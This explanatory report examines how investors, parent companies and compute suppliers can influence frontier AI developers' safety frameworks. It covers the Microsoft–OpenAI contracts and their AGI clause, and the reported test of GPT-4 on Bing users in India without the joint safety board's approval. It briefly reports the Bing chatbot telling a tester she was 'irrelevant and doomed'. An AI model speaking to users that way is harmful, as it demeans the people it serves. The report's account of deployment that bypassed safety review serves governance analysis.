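# How investors, parent companies and compute suppliers influence AI developers' safety policies

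## Who funds and owns the frontier AI developers, and what would count as influence

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Five of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk and makes Grok. Training and running their models takes a great deal of money and a great many specialised chips. Meta and Google DeepMind can draw on advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had to find outside investors, and they rent much of their computing from cloud companies, some of which both invest in and compete with them.

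All five have published safety promises. Their backers (investors, parent companies and suppliers) have an interest in what those promises cost, and some have enough power over a developer to press for changes. Holding that power, using it and getting the changes are different things, and there is much less public evidence for each than for the one before.

### What a safety framework promises, and who can change it

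A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

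The core of a framework is a promise to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches a chosen test result. The developer chooses a result that would signal a particular capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says the developer should also commit to pausing if the safeguards are not ready. The paper graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores assess the written frameworks and don't measure whether companies followed them.

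They found that most developers hedged serious steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A developer that gives way to a backer under such wording may not have broken any promise.

A framework is a company policy, so the board of directors, or the executives it has delegated the job to, can rewrite it. A backer that does not control the board has to persuade those people, pressure them or get them replaced. California's SB 53 adds a small constraint. It requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Because the fine is for violating the framework, a company under pressure has some reason to weaken its commitments before it would break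 them.

### Owners, funders and suppliers

A corporate parent is a company that owns or controls a developer, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. A compute partner is a cloud or chip company that supplies the computing power a developer uses to train and run its models, and it often invests in the developer too. A control right is a contractual or voting power to approve, block or be consulted on a company's decisions, which large shareholders do not always have.

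When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, for example, it valued Microsoft's investment at about $135 billion, or 27% of the company (OpenAI, 2025). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held slightly less, about $130 billion, but it controls the business (The Decoder, *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*). In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up a control right, its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. New share sales had reduced Microsoft's stake to about 25% by the end of June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026).

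Those share sales brought in other backers. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, were the main investors in a $122 billion round in March 2026, which Microsoft also joined, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, according to the Chinese financial news site 每经网 (*软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion from investors the sources did not name (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

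Anthropic separated investment from voting power more thoroughly. Alongside its public offering in November 2026, it sold AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC about $26 billion of Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, while a trust without a financial stake elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon's 14.6% stake and Google's 13.4% stake are also Class N.

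OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. This duty gives directors legal discretion to put safety ahead of profit, but does not specify when they should.

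Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, his rocket company, which bought xAI for stock in February 2026, valuing it at about $250 billion (The Next Web, 2026). SpaceX has since listed on the Nasdaq. It had 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares in mid-October, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B shares elect a majority of the board and carry ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, so they account for about 87% of all votes. Musk held 93.6% of the Class B shares before the listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. If he still does, those shares give him about 81% of all votes.

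The table shows the position in early December 2026. Microsoft's percentage dates from June, SoftBank's from October, and Amazon's and Google's from November.

| Developer | Who controls it | Main owners and funders | Main sources of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation; Microsoft (about 25%); SoftBank (about 13%); Amazon; Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon and others |
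| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through one special share; a trust elects most directors | Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), both without votes; Microsoft, Nvidia and other chip companies; public shareholders | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its corporate parent | Alphabet | Google's own data centres and chips |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, through shares with extra votes | Public shareholders; Meta's own revenue | Mainly Meta's own data centres |
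| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, its corporate parent | SpaceX and its public shareholders | SpaceX's own data centres |

A few companies have ties to more than one frontier developer. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and also has a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on the Anthropic stake in July, then bought more in November. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet owns one frontier developer outright and 13.4% of another, and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, was on SpaceX's board when it prepared to list. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own subsidiary, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios's *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The contract runs through 2029, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

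Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, and warned of conflicts of interest. These overlapping roles also make influence harder to trace. If OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened a rule in the same quarter, a shared investor could explain it, but so could competition between the two companies, even if nobody had asked for the change.

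Suppliers also depend on AI developers for revenue. OpenAI has more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments, according to a July report that Deutscher cites, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft could hurt OpenAI badly by cutting it off, but would hurt itself so much that OpenAI might not believe the threat.

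### What a backer might change

A backer might affect the text of a framework, for example by getting a threshold raised or a required test removed. The text is public, so anyone can compare two editions, and Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. They add that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat from earlier commitments.

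Compliance with a safety framework is harder to observe than changes to its text. A developer can leave the framework unchanged and still cut its testers' time from two weeks to two days. Outsiders might learn of the cut only if an employee discloses it or a court orders the company to hand over documents.

A backer could also affect the people who enforce the policy, such as directors, the executive responsible for risk, or staff senior enough to object and be heard. A change of personnel may remove the person most likely to insist on the policy without changing its text. Many developers' policies provide for few such people. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework zero for naming a dedicated executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail.

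Commercial pressure would often fall most naturally on the timing of releases, since backers have their own sales plans and earnings dates. A developer can bring a launch forward by a month without breaking a written rule. Whether that affects safety depends on how the developer would have used the month. If the tests were already complete, launching early may do no harm.

### A test for influence

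To say that a backer influenced a developer's safety policy is to make a claim about cause, and four things have to hold.

1. Means: the backer had something the developer needed or could not ignore, such as votes, a control right, unpaid investment or computing.
2. Request: the backer asked for something, or threatened something.
3. Change: the developer's conduct changed, whether in the text, compliance, enforcers or timing.
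4. Cause: evidence shows that the request brought about the change, and that the developer would otherwise have acted differently.

Company filings provide plenty of evidence about the means of influence. Evidence of requests is harder to find because they are mostly made by private email and telephone. Evidence of cause is the scarcest because it has to show what the decision-makers were thinking and when. A dated internal memo or testimony under oath can show this if it also addresses other explanations, such as a rival's launch, a new law, a surprising test result, or executives who wanted the change anyway.

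A hypothetical case illustrates how a persuasive story of influence can fail to establish causation. Larkfield, a developer, rents all its computing from Corvane, a cloud company that also owns 15% of Larkfield. Larkfield's framework requires six weeks of outside testing for biological risks before any release. In March, a Corvane vice-president emails Larkfield's chief executive to complain that six weeks of testing will make the next model miss Corvane's June sales conference. He adds that Corvane will give the spare chips to another customer if the launch slips. In May, Larkfield publishes a new edition of its framework that cuts the testing period from six weeks to two, and it releases the model in time for the conference.

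Corvane tried to influence Larkfield's framework, but the change it wanted was already under way. Larkfield's own safety team had proposed the two-week rule in January, after the outside testers finished three rounds in nine days each, and the board approved it in February, a month before Corvane's email. Because means, request and change are all present, a journalist who obtained the email could wrongly conclude that Corvane caused the change.

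Now suppose that nobody outside Larkfield ever sees the board minutes. The email and the new edition would look like cause and effect, and it would be reasonable to suspect Corvane, but evidence that one caused the other would still be missing. The right conclusion would be that influence has not been shown, which is a weaker claim than that it did not happen.

The test is deliberately strict and will miss some real influence. Executives who know that their largest investor dislikes delays may never propose one, so there is no request to find. An investor can also choose developers whose policies already suit it. Both could affect how cautious the industry is over time while leaving little evidence in any single decision.

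The test applies equally to backers who want a developer to slow down. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus. A cloud company that resells Claude to business customers has reason to worry about a model that leaks their data or helps someone attack them, and it might well ask for more testing. A demand for delay needs the same proof that it caused the developer's decision as a demand for speed does. The motive may also be mixed. If Google pressed Anthropic to hold back a new Claude model for another month of tests, the extra month could make Claude safer and also help Google sell Gemini.

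## The Microsoft–OpenAI contracts from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have made five main agreements, in 2019, 2021, 2023, October 2025 and April 2026. Company announcements, court papers and press reports describe no term that let Microsoft order OpenAI to release a model. But the contracts indirectly affected OpenAI's freedom to be cautious, because they influenced how much a delay would cost and whether Microsoft could still use a model that OpenAI kept from the public.

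Much of the detail came out through a lawsuit in which Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The suit also names Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents. Many are exhibits that Musk's side chose to support his claims, so they are good evidence of particular terms and emails but a poor guide to how the two companies usually dealt with each other.

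### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until March 2019, when it announced a for-profit subsidiary that would cap investors' returns. Profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft's cap was $20 billion, twenty times its investment, according to a January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw).

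Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that month that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, adding, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded, and the cap did not apply to those sales. An investor far below its cap gains from faster growth much as an ordinary shareholder does. Hood's email suggests that the cap gave OpenAI little protection from a backer's interest in speed, but it does not show that Microsoft asked OpenAI to move faster.

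Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. In return, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to commercialise one of them for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. The court's summary includes no deadline for releasing the model.

The investment also gave Microsoft a say in "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire describes. These included reorganising the company, paying out money to the partners, merging with another business and winding the company up. The for-profit was a limited partnership, in which the investors, known as limited partners, supply money and leave the management to someone else. A Major Decision needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed.

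Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the contributions. The other limited partners had put in about $176 million in total, far short of a majority. Microsoft alone could therefore block any Major Decision or give the investors' approval for it.

The reported examples of decisions Microsoft could veto do not include releasing or withholding a model, so OpenAI could probably have cancelled a launch without asking Microsoft. The veto mattered more for drastic forms of caution. OpenAI promised in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-minded project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI had wanted to do that by merging with the other project, it would have needed Microsoft's consent.

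The contract terms that tied Microsoft's rights or payments to whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) are known as the AGI clause. The 36-page agreement, which became public at Musk's trial in 2026, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology.

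Some Microsoft executives objected to the clause as arbitrary and unenforceable, according to *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI. On paper, the clause let OpenAI's nonprofit board cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from the most powerful systems by making a finding of fact.

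### Wider access in 2021 and 2023

In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion, with its return capped at $12 billion, and received broader rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. During the negotiations Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Microsoft by email that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He was discussing commercial terms and did not mention safety. Microsoft did not disclose the deal until January 2023, so for almost two years outsiders underestimated how much OpenAI owed to one backer.

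By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Microsoft was investing another $10 billion. Microsoft would take nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment up to a cap, a person familiar with the deal told Fortune (2023). Musk's lawyer later pointed out in court that the new contract extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI, gave Microsoft exclusive commercial rights, and let it embed 20 engineers across OpenAI over the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that one in ten OpenAI engineers would then be Microsoft employees (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

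Embedded engineers could have learned early about a model's abilities, faults and delays. That might have helped Microsoft press for a launch or notice a safety problem. The trial coverage does not establish which happened, or whether Microsoft filled all 20 places. A joint Microsoft–OpenAI body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), was formally responsible for pre-release review.

The wider access is harder to establish, because it seems to contradict the AGI clause. In July 2024, OpenAI still stated on its website that Microsoft's licences excluded AGI. Yet The Decoder relayed a claim from an unnamed source that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. In June 2025, Jin reported that Microsoft wanted *exclusive* access after an AGI declaration. These two reports could both be true if Microsoft already had some access until 2030 and wanted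 it to be exclusive or to last longer. In that case, OpenAI's public description overstated the board's power to keep its most capable systems from Microsoft.

The 2023 agreement also changed the definition of AGI. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported this, and Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

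### The $92 billion target

Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The figure is the sum of the caps on returns from its three investments: $20 billion on the first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the last $10 billion. At that target, Microsoft would get back about seven times the $13 billion it had invested.

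The target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, but the sources disagree about how much of the target the increase covered. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* and Luciano-Adams apply it to the whole $92 billion. The court order applies it only to the $60 billion from the 2023 round, which leaves $32 billion fixed. The table shows both versions, assuming that the first increase came in January 2025 and that Microsoft had received nothing yet. It leaves out an inflation adjustment that Luciano-Adams mentions.

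| Date | If all $92 billion grows | If only the 2023 round's $60 billion grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | $92.0 billion | $92.0 billion |
| January 2025 | $110.4 billion | $104.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $132.5 billion | $118.4 billion |
| January 2027 | $159.0 billion | $135.7 billion |
| January 2028 | $190.8 billion | $156.4 billion |

This was a ceiling on Microsoft's share of future profits, not a debt, so OpenAI could postpone a model without missing a payment. Nadella told Musk's lawyer that Microsoft's return might equally have been zero or negative.

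Postponing could still cost the nonprofit a lot. The investors' targets totaled $275 billion and had to be met before the nonprofit received the remaining profits. David Schizer, a tax law scholar who testified for Musk, said the nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total. The first 20% increase would have added $12 billion to $18.4 billion to Microsoft's claim, two to three times the nonprofit's target.

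A board that delayed profits for safety would therefore have reduced the money available for its own mission, though it might have judged the delay worthwhile. None of the trial coverage shows directors considering this formula in deciding when to release a model. The October 2025 restructuring ended the formula by replacing these profit rights with shares.

### What an AGI declaration could cost Microsoft

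According to OpenAI's published account of the older terms, Microsoft would have kept its rights to existing models after an AGI declaration but lost its rights to new ones. It would then have had to sell ageing models to its cloud customers while OpenAI offered better ones. Neither company has published an estimate of what this would have cost Microsoft.

The lost payments are easier to estimate. OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, and under the October 2025 terms those payments would have stopped accruing once AGI was verified. The announcement does not give the percentage. If it were 20%, OpenAI's 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion would have brought Microsoft about $4 billion. For each year sooner that AGI was verified, Microsoft would have lost at least that much, and more as OpenAI grew.

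With so much money at stake, a declaration of AGI would have been hard to trust. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI too early, since that would have freed it from sharing its technology and revenue. But it might also have kept quiet about a real breakthrough to avoid a fight with Microsoft, which could have disputed a declaration in court, withheld investment or used its veto.

The profit test reduced the risk of a premature declaration but made the declaration nearly useless as a warning. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn very little. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so a dangerous model could have arrived years before the company could show that its systems were able to earn $100 billion.

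The two chief executives also had these incentives when they spoke about AGI in public. In February 2025 Nadella called claims to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have meant it, but Microsoft would have lost money if OpenAI had claimed AGI and been believed. Altman said that August that AGI was "not a super useful term", which The Decoder noted when the companies later signed another contract that depended on the term.

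### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but also that its rights over Major Decisions covered the conversion. A financing round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could also hold up that money by withholding consent.

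According to Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, the negotiations went so badly that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust suit. Jin writes that Microsoft wanted either to remove the AGI clause or to keep exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI was declared. The final agreement gave Microsoft much of what it wanted and allowed OpenAI to restructure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring but added their own safety conditions.

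OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone whether the company had reached AGI, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. This requirement protected Microsoft from a declaration made for commercial reasons, and it could have made an honest one more believable. But under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and it had no power to examine a model that OpenAI had decided not to call AGI.

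Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". According to OpenAI's public account, the earlier terms had excluded AGI completely. OpenAI did not say what the guardrails were or who would judge them. The condition might have let OpenAI refuse to hand over a model that it thought Microsoft could not run safely, or it might have required only filters on the model's answers.

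Under the agreement's separate terms for research, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. These research rights included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". They excluded model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Microsoft retained its rights to those under other terms.

If OpenAI trained a model, found that it was good at breaking into computer systems, and decided to use it only internally, Microsoft might still have a claim to the model or to the methods behind it. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether Microsoft could have run or sold such a model, or only studied how OpenAI built it. This matters because keeping a dangerous model in-house is one of the simplest precautions a developer can take.

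Another change made it less likely that a safety pause at OpenAI would slow the whole field, because Microsoft, formerly its exclusive partner, could carry on with OpenAI's methods. The earlier contract had restricted Microsoft from developing AGI on its own, according to Jin, but the new one let it do so alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to thresholds based on the amount of computing involved. These thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have affected Microsoft for some time.

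OpenAI gained some freedom too. It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria, and it could develop some products with other companies. But it also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### The April 2026 agreement

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they rewrote the deal within two months.

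Cloud sales seem to have been the immediate cause of the changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that OpenAI planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft worried this would breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms personally. Nothing in that account suggests that a safety concern prompted the changes.

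Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, though they normally launch first on Microsoft's. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has also stopped paying OpenAI a 20% share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Before April, a verified AGI declaration would have ended the revenue share, but the payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). Willison and The Decoder both took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

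This removed the main financial reason for either company to be less than honest about AGI. Declaring that AGI has been reached also no longer has any announced contractual effect, so OpenAI's board can be honest about AGI without changing Microsoft's rights.

Delays may also matter less to Microsoft than they did. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026), which relies on one unnamed source. Assuming OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, it would reach the cap after earning $190 billion. If OpenAI expects to earn that much before the payments end, delaying a model by three months would postpone some of Microsoft's money without reducing the total. If it falls short, Microsoft loses its share of any revenue lost to the delay. Either way, Microsoft benefits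 when OpenAI grows faster, because it owns about a quarter of the company.

### Safety brake or bargaining chip

The AGI clause looked like a safety measure because it denied a profit-seeking company access to the most powerful systems. The article *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities, but also gave OpenAI a possible way out of the contract and leverage in renegotiations.

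The clause had serious gaps as a way to slow OpenAI down. In the published accounts, a declaration restricted Microsoft but left OpenAI free to release the system. The accounts describe no requirement for OpenAI to pause, run more tests or add safeguards. It was also hard to determine when the clause should take effect. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can tell that a system outperforms people at economically valuable work without deploying it. If not, the clause would have taken effect only after the system was in use.

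The AGI clause could still have done some good. A board that distrusted Microsoft's handling of a very capable model would have had a legal ground for refusing to share it, which would have left one fewer place where someone could misuse or steal the model. OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause, so nobody knows whether the refusal would have survived a lawsuit.

The evidence that the clause served as a bargaining chip is better, though mostly circumstantial. Microsoft asked for the clause to be removed or weakened, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the October 2025 agreement settled both matters together, changing the terms in Microsoft's favor. Microsoft's pressure probably helped bring about the change, since OpenAI had little reason to give up a way out of the contract without getting something in return.

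Microsoft therefore influenced who may use OpenAI's most advanced models, which is a safety matter even though the deal did not change the text of OpenAI's safety framework. The extent of that influence is less certain. The Decoder had reported earlier that both companies were considering dropping the clause as part of the restructuring, and OpenAI may have come to see it as a nuisance. The deal also covered shares, cloud purchases and product rights, so nobody outside the negotiations can say what OpenAI received for this specific concession.

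Both readings can be true. OpenAI's founders may have wanted the clause for safety in 2019, and its executives may have traded it away in 2025 because it had become valuable to Microsoft.

### Terms that remain unpublished

The trial made the 2019 contract public, but the court order only summarises the 2021 and 2023 amendments. The exact wording of the 2023 terms on Microsoft's access to AGI would show whether OpenAI's board could ever have withheld AGI from Microsoft.

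The October 2025 announcement omits the figures for the compute thresholds, the capability criteria for open-weight models, and the rules for choosing the expert panel. It also does not define "appropriate safety guardrails" or state whether Microsoft kept any approval rights after the restructuring.

The April 2026 announcement omits the revenue percentage and the cap. It also does not specify whether the guardrails, the compute thresholds and the rights to internal research models remain in force. These terms matter more for safety than the payment figures because they determine whether OpenAI can withhold a dangerous model.

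OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A public prospectus would normally describe contracts as important as these, though US rules let companies black out some commercially sensitive terms.

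## The joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board and the early release of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so a model could reach the public through Microsoft before OpenAI released it. The two companies created the Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Former OpenAI employees say that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

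### How the board worked

The fullest public description of the DSB is in a paper that Microsoft prepared in October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. Their staff then wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence could include tests by outside experts and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft alone ran a second review of the finished product.

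The paper says that the board had reviewed "several frontier models", but GPT-4 is the only one it names. It doesn't say who sat on the board, how members reached a decision, or what would happen if one company went ahead without approval. The press and trial accounts of the India test don't give these details either, so it is unclear whether the board could have stopped Microsoft or only objected.

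It is also unclear when the board was set up. According to Microsoft's paper, the joint review process began in 2021. But Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said in June 2024 that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved GPT-4 in early 2023. Both statements could be true if the companies began joint reviews in 2021 and set up the DSB in its later form after GPT-4. In that case, the former employees may be using the later name for an earlier body.

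It is also unclear whether the joint board still exists. In April 2024 The Information described a Microsoft Deployment Safety Board that had to approve any AI model the company published, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft may have extended the joint board's work to its own models or given a separate body the same name.

Each company now describes safety reviews of its own. OpenAI (2025) says its oversight includes an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to executives, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its nonprofit board that can halt a model's release. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft reviewed every flagship OpenAI model that it added to its cloud service in 2024. The company reported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products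 and features in the year to June 2026 (*Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026). These reviews could do much of the DSB's work, but neither company has a say in reviews that the other runs alone.

### The India test

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". By November 2022 it was publicly testing the Bing chatbot there, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

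One tester complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wanted Microsoft to remove it or fix it completely. A customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know which product they were discussing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The complaints are good evidence that the chatbot behaved badly, but they don't show which model it was running.

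The allegation about the safety board became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, described the India test to The New York Times. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

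Shaw disputed this. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after the earlier board had approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman did not address the India tests in her published comments. She said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the test used GPT-4 and that Microsoft lacked the joint board's approval. An independent OpenAI director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises the report. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test.

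According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 added that OpenAI had advised against the test. The summary also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, but then communication within OpenAI also failed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

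Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft then reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit this if it were false, so the confirmation would be strong evidence that the model was GPT-4. But Madhyamam's report is second-hand, and the confirmation it describes does not address whether the board approved the test.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

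The first reported sworn account came a month later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her team, AGI readiness, which studied the risks of very capable AI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

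Campbell said the model itself had not presented a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" so that it would know people were reliably following its safety processes.

According to Microsoft's paper, a model's capability triggered the review, and GPT-4 was the most capable model OpenAI had, so even a small trial of a fairly harmless chatbot called for a full review. The review also included finding out what a model could do, so a company that skips it because the model seems safe is assuming the result.

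Schizer, who also testified about the nonprofit's finances, made a similar point. "What matters is the process issue", he told the court.

OpenAI's lawyers tried to put Campbell's criticism in context. She agreed under their questioning that building AGI probably required significant funding, and said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Neither answer contradicts what she said about India.

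Her testimony carries more weight than Kokotajlo's interview because she gave it under oath and faced cross-examination. But TechCrunch doesn't explain how she knew about the missing review. She may have seen the evidence herself, or she may have heard the same account from colleagues that Kokotajlo heard, in which case her testimony doesn't independently confirm his.

Campbell also said that OpenAI had changed more broadly, from a research organisation into one "more like a product-focused organization". According to the Piedmont Exedra, she was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Asked about the computing power OpenAI got through deals with Microsoft, she said OpenAI needed it for commercial products but not necessarily for its mission. This is hard to reconcile with her answer about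 funding, unless she thought OpenAI could pursue its mission without building AGI itself.

TechCrunch lists the India release among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI has replied to such accounts by citing an independent review that found the board did not act over "product safety or security" (Fortune, 2024). Both claims can be true if the directors objected mainly to Altman not telling them about the test.

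### The Bing chatbot launch in February 2023

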